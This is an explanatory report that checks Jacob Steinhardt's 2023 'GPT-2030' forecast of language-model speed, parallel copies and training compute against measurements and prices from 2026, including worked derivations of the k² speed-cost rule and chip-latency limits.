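# The 2023 "GPT-2030" projections of language model capabilities and how they have tracked through 2026

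## What the 2023 forecast said and how it was made

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from huge quantities of text and use them to write new text, including essays, proofs and code. They became widely known in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. On 7 June 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published a forecast for 2030 on his blog, Bounded Regret. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* describes an imaginary model, GPT2030, with the abilities, speed and computing resources that he projected for 2030 from the trends of 2023.

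Steinhardt wrote the forecast because progress in language models kept surprising people. GPT-4 had surprised many with its coding and letter-writing. The year before, Google's mathematics model Minerva had surprised Steinhardt and many competitive forecasters. He thought it better to be surprised in 2023 than in 2030, when the system would already be on its way to users. He doubted that GPT2030 would be "GPT-4 but a bit better", and he wanted people to start asking about effects on the scale of a trillion dollars or ten million lives. His *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (November 2023) used the same hypothetical model in four disaster scenarios, including a cyberattack that brings down the world's digital infrastructure and the release of engineered pathogens.

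### Tokens, forward passes and FLOPs

A language model reads and writes in tokens, chunks of text that are usually a word or a piece of one. Steinhardt used a ratio of 1.33 tokens per word, which he took from OpenAI, though he suspected that 1.5 or even 2 was more accurate. A model's weights are numbers that set how strongly each of its simple processing units affects the next. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion weights.

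Training finds good values for those weights. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the error. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) says the first and most expensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Inference comes after training, when the finished model answers questions with its weights fixed.

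A language model produces each token with one forward pass, which runs all the text so far through the model's layers. A 500-token answer takes 500 forward passes, one after another, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A thousand copies of a model can answer a thousand people at once, but none of them gets an answer sooner. The speed of one copy is therefore a different quantity from the total output of all the copies, and Steinhardt forecast the two separately.

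The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or one multiplication. Steinhardt explains in *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, a technical companion to the forecast, that a forward pass takes about two FLOPs per weight, one to multiply and one to add. For GPT-3, that makes 350 billion FLOPs per token. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, about as many as the finished model would use to write 900 billion tokens. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOPs in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

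Much of the forecast depends on the fact that training a model takes far more compute than running it. Anyone with enough chips to train a model can use them to run many copies of it. To express the copies' output in human terms, Steinhardt assumed that people think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute, a rate he calls human speed.

### First-order forecasting

People often forecast AI progress by starting from the best current system and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable. Steinhardt argues that in a fast-moving field, these improvements are too small. His alternative, first-order forecasting, is to measure how fast something has been improving, extend that rate into the future, and then ask what might slow it down or speed it up.

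The name comes from the mathematics of approximation. A zeroth-order approximation treats a quantity as constant, while a first-order approximation draws a line through its recent values. Steinhardt teaches both to undergraduates, and his lecture notes, *Forecasting zeroth and first order*, begin with homework. A student looks over the problems and estimates seven hours, although the last three assignments took between 12 and 16. The student would do better to take the average of the last few and ignore the details. This is zeroth-order forecasting in the strict sense, and for homework it works well. (In the essay Steinhardt uses the term more loosely, for the habit of taking the present and adding a bit.)

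Assuming that things will stay as they are works badly for anything that is growing. In February 2020 most people would have agreed that Covid cases were going to rise, yet they expected the world at the end of March to look much as it did in mid-February. Extending a straight line through the case numbers on a logarithmic scale, which assumes growth by the same factor in every period, would have given them a better forecast, and it predicted cases quite well from mid-February to the end of March. A line through the number of free intensive-care beds would have shown almost no change. The method therefore depends on picking the quantity that drives the others. For GPT2030, Steinhardt looked at the computing power and data used in training, yearly gains on standard tests, and how fast existing models write.

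The notes also include a few trends that must end. Tesla's revenue grew by about 50% a year from 2015 to 2020; at that rate, Tesla would make up more than half of the US economy by 2035. Covid cases were doubling perhaps every 4.5 days in early 2020, a rate that would have infected everyone on Earth within four months. Steinhardt thinks hard limits like these give a rough bound on how long a trend can last, but that most people still underestimate how long trends continue.

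One of Steinhardt's examples, the growth in computing power behind the largest AI experiments, shows a weakness in extending trends. The notes put that growth at about tenfold a year since 2012, and Steinhardt guessed that it would continue for another four years. The later textbook version, *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, gives the tenfold rate only for 2012 to 2018. A footnote there lists two successive record holders, at 1.35 × 10²⁴ and 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which suggests that the recent rate was closer to a doubling each year. Over seven years, tenfold growth multiplies a quantity by ten million and doubling multiplies it by 128, so the choice of which years to measure can matter more than any later step in the forecast. For GPT2030, Steinhardt combined other people's projections into an estimate of about 10²⁸ FLOPs for a training run in 2030. That implies growth of roughly 2.8 times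 a year from GPT-3 onward, much closer to doubling than to tenfold growth. The Berkeley course was still teaching the method in spring 2025 from Steinhardt's slides, *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* (2025).

The essay's forecast for speed is a median guess, not a trend extrapolated from data. Steinhardt spent more than ten hours on figures for model sizes and chips and was still very uncertain whether bigger models or better hardware would have the larger effect on speed.

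Another difficulty has the opposite effect. He expected GPT2030 to speed up machine learning research, but the somewhat weaker models of 2027 or 2028 should speed it up too, and so bring GPT2030's abilities forward. None of his calculations has an explicit term for this, though he did allow for a shortage of good training text, which would slow progress. The forecast is therefore somewhat cautious on this point.

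### The five properties

| Property of GPT2030 | Median forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at specific tasks | Superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, and potentially at protein engineering | No range |
| Speed of one copy | 5 times human speed, or 125 times for five times the price per FLOP | 0.5 to 20 times, at the ordinary price |
| Total work from the computing power used in training | 1.8 million years at human speed | 0.4 to 10 million years |
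| Learning shared between copies | 2,500 human-equivalent years a day | No range |
| Kinds of training data | Text and images plus others, possibly molecular structures, network traffic, machine code, astronomical images and brain scans | No range |

The ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile of Steinhardt's estimates, so he gave each true value a 50% chance of falling outside its range. He thought the ranges were probably too narrow, because he had worked out one main line of development and left no room for other possibilities. They are still wide, and the low end for speed is a model that thinks half as fast as a person.

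How long the 1.8 million years of work would take depends on how many copies run at once and how fast each one works. In Steinhardt's example, 1.8 million copies running at five times human speed would finish in 2.4 months. These are years of work without sleep or weekends. According to *How much is 1.8 million years of work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 40 million people working ordinary hours could do as much in the same time. That is more than all the software engineers in the world (around 30 million) and nearly as many people as Germany's labour force. By the post's estimate, 2,500 years a day is about a third of the daily study of all the world's PhD students and more than ten times the daily work of all AI researchers.

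These conversions measure only the volume of work. Ten thousand years of mediocre work on a hard problem may produce nothing, and models in 2023 were wordy, so a word of their output typically accomplished less than a word of human thought. Steinhardt warned against picturing GPT2030 as a "sped-up human" and preferred "sped-up worker", one whose strengths and weaknesses might seem odd to an employer.

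### What would hold it back

The first obstacle Steinhardt names is that odd skill profile. Human abilities come from evolution and models' abilities come from internet data, so there's no reason the same tasks should be easy for both. Researchers now call this profile jagged. Bengio and colleagues found early in 2026 that leading systems did very well on difficult tests while failing at some basic tasks, and that they performed worse in languages that are rare in their training data.

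Experiments take time and money no matter how fast the experimenter thinks. A model that works 125 times faster than a chemist still has to wait for the reaction to finish, and a machine learning experiment occupies chips for as long as it runs.

In 2023, a model could write a few thousand tokens of reasoning before it got stuck and the quality dropped. Steinhardt guessed that GPT2030 would work for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or redirect it, though he called this estimate very rough. At five times human speed, a person would have to step in every several hours. This would severely constrain a workforce of a million copies, and he considered limited autonomy a main bottleneck on how much the model could speed up research.

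From these obstacles he drew conditions that a task should meet if GPT2030 is to transform it:

1. The task uses skills at which the model is strong relative to people.
2. Any data it needs from the outside world is quick and easy to collect.
3. Someone can break it down in advance into pieces that the model does reliably, or else there is a clear, automatic measure of success to steer by.

Mathematics research meets all of them, since it needs no laboratory and proofs can be checked. Much of social science meets them in part. Steinhardt points to papers in which most of the labour is finding interesting sources, sorting and labelling them, and extracting the patterns. Labelling splits easily into small subtasks, and the data comes quickly if the sources are online or an internet survey can supply them. A study that has to follow a thousand families for ten years fails the second condition,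 because working faster does not shorten the wait for data.

The conditions matter for judging the forecast because they separate what GPT2030 can do from what it changes. A model could be superhuman at a task yet barely change the surrounding profession if people in that profession spend most of their time waiting for data. The conditions also show how much depends on autonomy. A model that could work alone for weeks would divide up tasks itself, so the third condition would matter much less. Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to have an even larger impact if it could run unattended for long periods.

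### Judging a 2030 forecast in 2026

The projections are for 2030, so in December 2026 a projection may already have come true or be on course to, but it cannot have failed yet.

Other forecasters have also graded predictions before their deadline. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, August 2026) reviews ten predictions for the end of that year. One had clearly come true, as several AI systems had perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, including on the hardest problem. A coherent four-minute film made from a one-paragraph request looked on track, while an AI-planned wedding for 100 guests did not look close. Another prediction, that AI would write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue, was harder to grade. AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain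 the results well enough to write the paper unaided. Whether the prediction had come true depended on whether one took it to be about the mathematics or the paper. Given such ambiguities, it is safest to judge Steinhardt's projections by their exact wording.

Forecasts can also be graded on pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the speed it had predicted in AI 2027, its detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027.

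Steinhardt's numbers grow by a constant factor each year, which affects what counts as being on course. He guessed that the computing power used to train GPT-4 could do 130,000 years of human-speed work, against 1.8 million for GPT2030. December 2026 is about halfway between the two models, so the figure should then be about 480,000 years. Averaging the two figures would give nearly a million and make a forecast that was on time look badly late.

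GPT2030 is a single system, so speed counts toward the forecast only in a model that is also good at the work. In Steinhardt's 2023 tests, one tiny open model already ran at more than 60 times human speed, but it lacked GPT2030's projected abilities.

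## How fast models write, and what extra speed costs

Steinhardt's median forecast that one copy of a model will run at five times human speed compares how fast the model writes tokens with how fast a person thinks. He considered several estimates of the human rate. Skilled readers take in about 300 words a minute. People speak at about 160 and can follow speech at two to three times that rate, or roughly 400. For thinking, he used a 2016 paper by Korba, which gives two rates. People tend to think in flashes of words rather than in sentences. Counting only the words in the flashes gives 380 a minute ("elliptic" thought), while counting the words in the full sentences they stand for gives about 4,200 ("extended" thought).

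Steinhardt settled on 380 because most of the figures lie between 300 and 400. This is a rather weak reason, because reading and listening are rates of taking words in and may be close to 380 by coincidence. The choice matters because every later figure in "human" units depends on it. The table below holds GPT2030's output fixed at 2,500 tokens a minute and changes only the human rate.

| Yardstick | Words a minute | Tokens a minute | Speed of GPT2030 | Total work, in years |
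|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 160 | 213 | 12 times human | 4.2 million |
| Reading | 300 | 400 | 6 times | 2.3 million |
| Elliptic thought | 380 | 500 | 5 times | 1.8 million |
| Listening | 400 | 533 | 4.7 times | 1.7 million |
| Extended thought | 4,200 | 5,600 | 0.45 times | 160,000 |

A model that reasons in complete sentences is arguably doing extended thought, and compared with human extended thought, GPT2030 would think at less than half the speed of a person. But the model's tokens are also finished writing, and nobody writes code, or an argument with references, at 380 words a minute. Using that rate as the human baseline therefore probably overstates models' relative speed at thinking and understates it at writing. Timing people and models on the same task would avoid the problem, but Steinhardt needed a unit he could apply to a model that did not exist yet.

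### Measured speeds

Lev McKinney ran the speed tests for the forecast in early April 2023. McKinney asked each model to count upward from 1 and cut it off after a set number of tokens, from 100 to 1,900 in steps of 100. Each run included a fixed wait before the model began to respond, plus time that grew with the length of the answer. Fitting a straight line to the times separates the two, and the line's slope is the time per token. GPT-4 wrote 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly human speed, and GPT-3.5-turbo, the smaller model behind the free ChatGPT, wrote 1,641.

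McKinney also timed seven open models from the Pythia family on a single A100, a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. The largest, with 12 billion weights, wrote 1,801 tokens a minute, and the smallest, with 70 million, wrote 31,809. Steinhardt estimated that a Pythia model k times larger was about k^0.6 times slower, so a model ten times larger was about four times slower. The effect of size on speed was one reason for his wide range.

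A single model's speed also changes over time. GPT-4 had sped up to about 720 tokens a minute by the week the forecast came out. A reader commenting on Steinhardt's essay later noted that a November 2023 version of GPT-4 ran at around 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after release and 1,200 later on. The matching version of GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 6,000 to 3,000. Providers probably run more requests on each chip as they gain customers, so speeds measured in launch week may not last.

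Companies now quote speeds in tokens per second, and human speed is 8.3 in that unit. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a service tier that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most intelligent model, at up to 750 tokens per second. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), this is up to 14 times the Standard speed, which puts Standard at about 53. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, measured GPT-6 Astra, a later and stronger OpenAI model, at 54. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* reports a median of 84 for the same model on OpenAI's faster, more expensive Fast tier, based on live traffic through Vercel's gateway, which passes developers' requests to AI providers. Context Studios' *GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* (2026) reports over 1,000 for a smaller OpenAI coding model released in February.

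| Model and service tier | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8.2 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, April 2023 | 27 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | about 53 | 6.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard | 54 | 6.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | 84 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | about 300 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 90 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | 120 |

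By Steinhardt's measure, models far more capable than GPT-4 already reach the median speed forecast for 2030 at the ordinary price. Steady growth from GPT-4's speed to five times human speed by 2030 would have reached only 2.2 times human speed by December 2026.

Extending that climb to 2030 would be a mistake, though. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists the minimum speed that OpenAI promises enterprise customers for each model on the Fast tier. The minimum is 80 tokens a second for both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 50 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came between them. OpenAI chose these minimums, so they are only rough evidence about typical speeds, but they show no upward trend over two years in which the models improved greatly.

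Writing speed hardly matters for short answers. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra, at its lowest reasoning setting, takes 2.46 seconds to start answering, long enough to write 130 tokens. McKinney's regression removes this wait, which is reasonable for a forecast about long stretches of work. But the multiples in the table therefore overstate how much faster a brief exchange feels.

Steinhardt chose five times partly because he thought further speed would bring diminishing practical benefits. This made sense in 2023, when a person read most of what a model wrote. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* puts the old standard at 10 tokens a second, about as fast as people read, and calls it obsolete now that models reason at length before answering and work through long loops of steps. Nobody reads most of those tokens, so reading speed no longer limits how much speed is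 worth buying. OpenAI describes researchers who used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and check the results the next morning. With the faster tier, they expect to get through several rounds in a working day.

### The k² rule

The forecast's second speed, 125 times that of a human at five times the price, comes from a rule Steinhardt worked out in 2022 for trading a chip's efficiency against its speed.

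A forward pass is mostly a chain of matrix multiplications, usually 100 to 200, and each can start only when the previous one has finished. For each multiplication, a chip fetches a matrix, which is a table of weights, from its memory and then does arithmetic with it. An A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second but can fetch only about 2 trillion bytes in that time. Each weight takes up two bytes, and a single request needs two operations on it. The chip therefore does one operation per byte when it could do about 150, and it spends more than 99% of its time waiting for memory.

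Providers usually batch requests, so that the chip fetches each weight once and applies it to a few hundred requests together. In one of Steinhardt's examples, a batch of 256 requests takes only a fifth longer than a single request. Batching makes each token much cheaper, but it doesn't speed up the response to any one request.

To speed up a single answer, the operator has to split the matrix multiplication between chips, which is called tiling. The operator cuts the matrix into square blocks, gives each chip one block and its share of the input, and adds up the results. Four chips in a two-by-two grid take about a quarter of the time one chip would. Using more chips with smaller blocks is faster still, until each chip has so little arithmetic to do that memory access again limits its speed.

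The algebra shows where that point lies. Let each block have m rows and m columns, and let the batch hold b requests. For one multiplication a chip performs 2m²b operations and moves 4mb + 2m² bytes to or from memory. If it can do C operations and move M bytes per second, and the network keeps up, the multiplication takes whichever of these is longer:

- arithmetic: 2m²b / C
- memory: (4mb + 2m²) / M

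The chip is fully used only when the arithmetic takes at least as long as the memory traffic. Under this condition, the time is shortest when m and b both equal 3C/M. Substituting these values into the first line gives a time of 54C²/M³, which is 0.7 microseconds (millionths of a second) for an A100.

If m and b both shrink by a factor of k, the arithmetic falls by k³, because it depends on m × m × b. The memory traffic falls by only k², because each of its terms multiplies two of these quantities. Memory traffic now takes longer than the arithmetic, so it sets the time for the multiplication, which is 1/k² of the original. In that time the chip does 1/k³ of the original arithmetic, so it runs at 1/k of its capacity. Each token therefore comes k² times faster and costs k times as much. With k = 5, a model that writes at five times human speed would reach 125 times human speed, at five times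 the price per token and with fewer copies running.

Speed rises with the square of the price, so doubling the price makes a model four times as fast, and paying ten times as much would make it 100 times as fast. Steinhardt expected this rule to hold up to speed-ups of at least 100 times.

He also identified a limit on the rule. Reading from memory or sending a message has a delay that does not shrink with the size of the message, and he put the total at one to two microseconds per multiplication. At five times human speed, a model with 160 multiplications in its chain has 150 microseconds for each, so the delay is negligible. At 125 times human speed, the forecast's second speed, it has only six. That speed is just achievable under the rule if the delay is as short as he estimated, but not if it is five times longer.

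### Why delays get in the way

In practice the delay is longer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, asked why companies do not serve models much faster if extra speed costs so little. Chips that share a multiplication have to combine their partial results before the next one can begin. On Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, starting that exchange takes about 6.8 microseconds with the quickest standard method, and starting the arithmetic takes another four. Together these delays exceed the six microseconds available at 125 times human speed, before any data has moved.

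The delay also grows with the number of chips taking part. Erdil's simplest model sets this against the benefit of sharing the work. If N chips serve one copy of the model, the time per token is

2a(√N − 1) + R/N

where R is the time one chip would need to read all the weights from memory, and a is the delay for one message between neighbouring chips, added up over every exchange in the forward pass. More chips make the second term smaller and the first term larger.

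For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, R is about 42 milliseconds and a is about 0.32 on H100s. Eight chips produce a token every 6.5 milliseconds, and 26 chips produce one every 4.3. With 100 chips, a token takes 6.2 milliseconds, so most of the gain over eight chips is lost. The fastest possible speed on H100s, however many are used, is 234 tokens a second, or 28 times human speed. Steinhardt estimated about 0.7 milliseconds a token for a model with a similar chain of multiplications on the older A100, which is six times faster than the best H100 result.

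The shortest possible time is roughly 3 × a^(2/3) × R^(1/3). Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can fetch per second, affects only R, so speed is proportional to the cube root of bandwidth, and a chip with eight times the bandwidth is only twice as fast. Model size affects both a and R. R is proportional to the number of weights, and a is proportional to the number of layers, which has tended to grow as the fourth root of the number of weights. Speed is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of model size, so a model four times as large runs half as fast.

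The model fits the evidence well for something so crude. Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights had best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Scaled up from the smallest model's time, the square-root law predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Groq, a chip company, sells a processor with 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. The predicted speedup is the cube root of 24, or 2.9, and in 2024 Groq was serving models two to three times as fast as the best provider on Nvidia chips. McKinney's exponent of 0.6 for the Pythia models is also close to a square root, although those models ran on one chip and so had no delays from communication between chips. Erdil warns against making too much of the agreement, because several effects the model ignores seem to cancel out.

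A fuller version of the model, which includes network traffic and the other fixed delays, gives the highest speed at which H100s could serve one request if cost didn't matter. GPT-4 could reach at most 106 tokens a second on 460 chips, or 13 times human speed, assuming it has the architecture that outside analysts attributed to it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, could reach at most 215 tokens a second, or 26 times human speed. The forecast's 125 times human speed would require 1,042 tokens a second.

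The argument rules out reaching 125 times by the forecast's method of using ordinary chips less efficiently, but it does not rule out other methods. Erdil took the delays from Nvidia's standard communication software, and a provider that wrote its own could shorten them. A different kind of chip could shorten them much more.

New generations of ordinary chips won't raise speeds quickly either. Erdil estimates that each Nvidia generation has increased the speed available at a given cost per token by about 25%. The last three generations in the comparison came out between 2017 and 2022, so the gain is roughly 10% a year. Steinhardt's formula gives a worse result for newer chips because their arithmetic has improved faster than their memory. Steinhardt's table rates the H100 twelve times worse than the A100 for fast tiled inference. Part of this gap arises because the table lists the H100 at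 2,000 trillion operations a second. Erdil gives half that for 16-bit arithmetic, which reduces the gap to a factor of about three. In Erdil's own model, the H100 is slightly faster, running a compressed Llama 3 70B at 152 tokens a second against the A100's 132, because the balance between arithmetic and memory matters less once delays dominate.

All these speeds assume short texts. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, and it has to fetch them all again for each new token. For Mistral Large 2, an open model with 123 billion weights, these results take up 360 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens, that is 36 gigabytes to fetch for every new token, for each user. The weights are 244 gigabytes, but all the users in a batch share them, so with more than seven users there are more stored results to fetch than weights. Erdil calculates that fetching the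 results for a text of this length costs at least $6 per million new tokens in chip time. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its stored results to about a sixth of the size and should be about six times cheaper at slow speeds. An agent that has been working for hours has built up a text this long, so the added cost applies to the long unattended work where the forecast's speed advantage would matter most.

### Drafting ahead and bigger chips

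Speculative decoding is one way to reduce waiting time without new hardware. A small, fast model drafts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. Checking is quick because the large model can process the drafted tokens in parallel. It accepts tokens in order until one fails, then replaces that token. The test compares the probabilities that the two models gave each token, so that the final text has exactly the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written all of it.

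The speedup depends on how often the large model accepts the small model's drafts. In the Llama family, Erdil found that large models accept 70% to 90% of the tokens drafted by a smaller model. If the rate is 80% and the small model drafts four tokens at a time, each pass of the large model yields about three tokens on average. If the small model also needs a tenth as long per token, each round takes 1.4 times as long as an ordinary pass, so text is generated about twice as fast. In Erdil's full model, speed also doubles at the same cost per token for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of that generation. Providers already seem to rely on the technique, since the best speed on the market for Llama 3 70B was higher than the maximum Erdil's model gives without it.

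Speculative decoding also makes speed depend on what the model is writing. Routine text is presumably easier to draft than a hard step in a proof. Counting upward from 1 is especially easy to draft, so repeating McKinney's test today might overstate a model's typical speed.

The other approach is to change the chip. Manufacturers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into dozens of chips. Cerebras, an American company, keeps nearly the whole wafer as one very large processor. Data that would otherwise have to travel between chips stays on the same piece of silicon, and the memory sits beside the circuits that use it. This design reduces both terms of Erdil's formula.

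The fastest speeds of 2026 come from Cerebras chips. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, the first OpenAI model to run on them, writes over 1,000 tokens a second. That is close to the forecast's second speed of 125 times human speed, but Spark is a reduced version of a larger model. GPT-5.6 Sol was a stronger test because it was OpenAI's most intelligent model when it was offered on the chips. It runs at 90 times human speed, so it writes in a little over five minutes what would take a person an eight-hour day. A leading model was therefore most of the way to the second speed by August 2026, though the announcement limited access to select customers while capacity grew.

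### What the speed tiers charge

Several companies now sell the same model at more than one speed, which allows a rough test of the k² rule on real prices. OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the Standard speed for twice the price. By the rule, twice the price should buy four times the speed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists output at $50 per million tokens on Standard, $100 on Fast and $300 on Ultrafast. Six times the price should buy 36 times the speed, and Ultrafast gives six to eight. (It is slightly less than six if Standard runs at the 54 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis measured.)

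Anthropic initially offered worse terms, charging six times the standard rate for 2.5 times the speed when it introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, according to dogwiz-blog's *Fast Mode* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's documentation. By Opus 4.8, it charged only twice the standard rate for the same speedup, according to Appwrite's *What is GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast?*

| Tier | Price, relative to standard | Speed by the k² rule | Actual speed, relative to standard |
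|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 6 times | 36 times | 2.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | 2 times | 4 times | 2.5 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast | 2 times | 4 times | up to 2.5 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | 2 times | 4 times | about 1.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | 6 times | 36 times | 6 to 8 times |

The 1.6 figure for GPT-6 Astra on Fast is Vercel's measurement of 84 tokens a second divided by Artificial Analysis's 54. It is approximate because the two companies measured different traffic.

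Every tier gives less extra speed for its price than the rule implies, but the rule is about the cost of running a model, not the price charged for it. If the rule were exactly right, running a model 2.5 times faster would cost OpenAI 1.6 times as much, and running it seven times faster would cost 2.6 times as much. OpenAI could be charging two and six times as much for these speeds and keeping the difference, so the prices don't refute the rule.

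There are clear signs that prices move independently of the hardware. Anthropic's price multiple fell from six to two with no change in the speed-up. For the newer GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI charges three times the Standard rate for Ultrafast until the end of February 2027 and six times from 1 March, and a change in chip efficiency is unlikely to explain that doubling. Customers on a fast tier are also paying for things other than speed. OpenAI advertises steadier response times on Fast, although it gives no speed guarantee there for GPT-6 Astra. The premium also applies to the tokens a model reads, which gain less from a faster tier because chips process them in parallel.

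The Standard tier also complicates the comparison. Steinhardt's starting point of five times human speed was for chips run at maximum throughput, and Standard probably already runs faster and less efficiently than that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists batch jobs, which can wait, at half the Standard rate. Some of that discount is for filling idle hours, but some of it may reflect larger batches and slower answers. In that case, the Standard price already includes the cheapest part of the speed-up. The rule describes ordinary chips used less efficiently, so it does not apply to Ultrafast on GPT-5.6 Sol, which uses different chips.

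The better evidence against the rule is the speed at which providers stop. Erdil worked out how much customers must value speed to explain the speeds on sale in 2024. The data fitted best if a token's value rose with roughly the cube of its speed, so that doubling the speed made it worth about eight times as much. Under the k² rule, doubling the speed raises the cost by only about 40%, so a provider with such customers would keep adding speed as long as the rule held. But the leading providers on Nvidia chips stopped at around 150 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B, close to the point where delays become the main limit under Erdil's formula.

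The forecast's second speed is only partly available to buyers in December 2026. Paying six times the price for GPT-6 Astra raises its speed from 6.5 to about 36 times human speed. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90 times human speed, but OpenAI had not published a price for it when the preview began.

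## How many copies could run at once

Speeding up a model leaves fewer copies running on the same chips, so the forecast also needed an estimate of how many copies could run. Steinhardt based this estimate on the training overhang, which is the amount of work a model could do if its owner used the same amount of computation to run it as to train it. The overhang is a minimum because the owner can buy or rent more chips.

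### From GPT-3 to 1.8 million years

For GPT-3, the overhang is about 900 billion tokens. A person would need 1.8 billion minutes, or about 3,400 years without a break, to think that many tokens.

The same number also follows from the amount of training data. In training, each token goes through a forward pass and then a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much compute. Training on one token therefore takes about as much compute as generating three, so the compute used for training could generate about three times as many tokens as the model trained on. The model's size cancels out, so forecasting the overhang amounts to forecasting how much data the model will learn from. The 1.8 million years come to about 470 trillion tokens of output, which implies roughly 160 trillion tokens of training data, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3.

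To project from GPT-3 to 2030, Steinhardt used a training computation of 10²⁸ FLOPs, about 33,000 times GPT-3's. This was the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between two forecasts. Besiroglu and colleagues had extrapolated from more than 500 existing models to 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, with a range from 5.1 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10³⁰. The forecasting site Metaculus predicted 2.3 × 10²⁷ for the start of 2031.

Only part of that growth goes into the overhang. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a model's size and its training data should increase in equal proportion as training computation grows. Each then grows as the square root of the computation, so 33,000 times the computation means about 180 times the data. By the same law, GPT-3 should have been four times smaller and trained on four times as much text, and correcting for this gives another factor of four.

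The remaining adjustment is for data. In the pessimistic case, good text such as books and scientific papers runs out by 2026, nothing replaces it, and the overhang grows eightfold instead of 180-fold. In the optimistic case, models write their own training text. In Steinhardt's example, a model writes 32 worked answers to each question and training keeps perhaps five of them. Each answer kept then takes 8.4 forward passes instead of three, and the overhang grows about 300-fold. He guessed that it would grow between 12-fold and 200-fold, with 100-fold as his middle estimate.

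| Step | Factor | Years at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | | 3,400 |
| Growth to 10²⁸ FLOPs under the Chinchilla law | 180 | 620,000 |
| Correction for GPT-3's size | 4 | 2.5 million |
| Scarce data | 100-fold growth in place of 180 | 1.36 million |
| Steinhardt's stated figure | | 1.8 million |

The last two rows should agree, but they don't. Reaching 1.8 million years would take 132-fold growth, and Steinhardt gives no step that accounts for the difference. The discrepancy hardly matters given his range of 0.4 to 10 million years. More oddly, the low end of his guess for growth, 12-fold, gives only 163,000 years, which falls outside that range even though he says he widened it.

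The assumed number of tokens per word matters about as much. If a word is two tokens, as Steinhardt suspected it might be, human speed rises to 760 tokens a minute and the estimate falls from 1.8 million years to 1.2 million.

### How long the work would take

Steinhardt's example of 1.8 million copies, each doing a year's work in 2.4 months, assumes enough hardware to repeat the training computation in 2.4 months. Elsewhere in the essay he assumes only that training takes less than 1.2 years, and concludes that the model's owner could run 1.5 million copies at human speed. Hardware that takes 1.2 years to train the model also takes 1.2 years to do 1.8 million years of work, whether it runs fast copies or a larger number of slow ones. Finishing in 2.4 months would take six times as many chips, enough to run nine million copies at human speed.

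The two claims are compatible because 1.2 years was an upper limit and 1.5 million copies was a lower limit. Bengio and colleagues describe training runs as lasting weeks or months, which also supports the shorter time. An owner whose chips did need 1.2 years could rent more. Steinhardt estimated that GPT-4's training used about 0.01% of the world's computing resources, and thought an organisation with strong reasons might run ten times as many copies as its training chips allow. He expected later training runs to use a larger share of the world's chips, which would leave fewer to rent.

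The chips used to train a model may also run fewer copies of it than the overhang implies, because they spend more of their time waiting for data from memory when generating text than when training.

The essay's first version mistakenly had 360,000 agents running at 125 times human speed, each finishing a year's work in three days. Tom Davidson, a researcher with his own model of AI progress, noticed that speeding up the agents this way would increase their total output. At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies do nine million years of work per year; 360,000 copies at 125 times would do 45 million, five times as much. Under the k² rule, total output should instead fall to a fifth. The correct number of agents is 1.8 million divided by 125, or 14,400. Steinhardt acknowledged and corrected the mistake, though a copy of the essay on a discussion forum still has 360,000.

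Even 14,400 agents at that speed would do about 4,900 years of work a day. The Effective Altruism Forum post's conversions put Amazon's workforce at around 900 years a day and all the world's mathematicians at just over 400. If the same chips ran agents at five times human speed, they would do about 25,000 years of work a day, roughly three times as much as all the world's PhD students.

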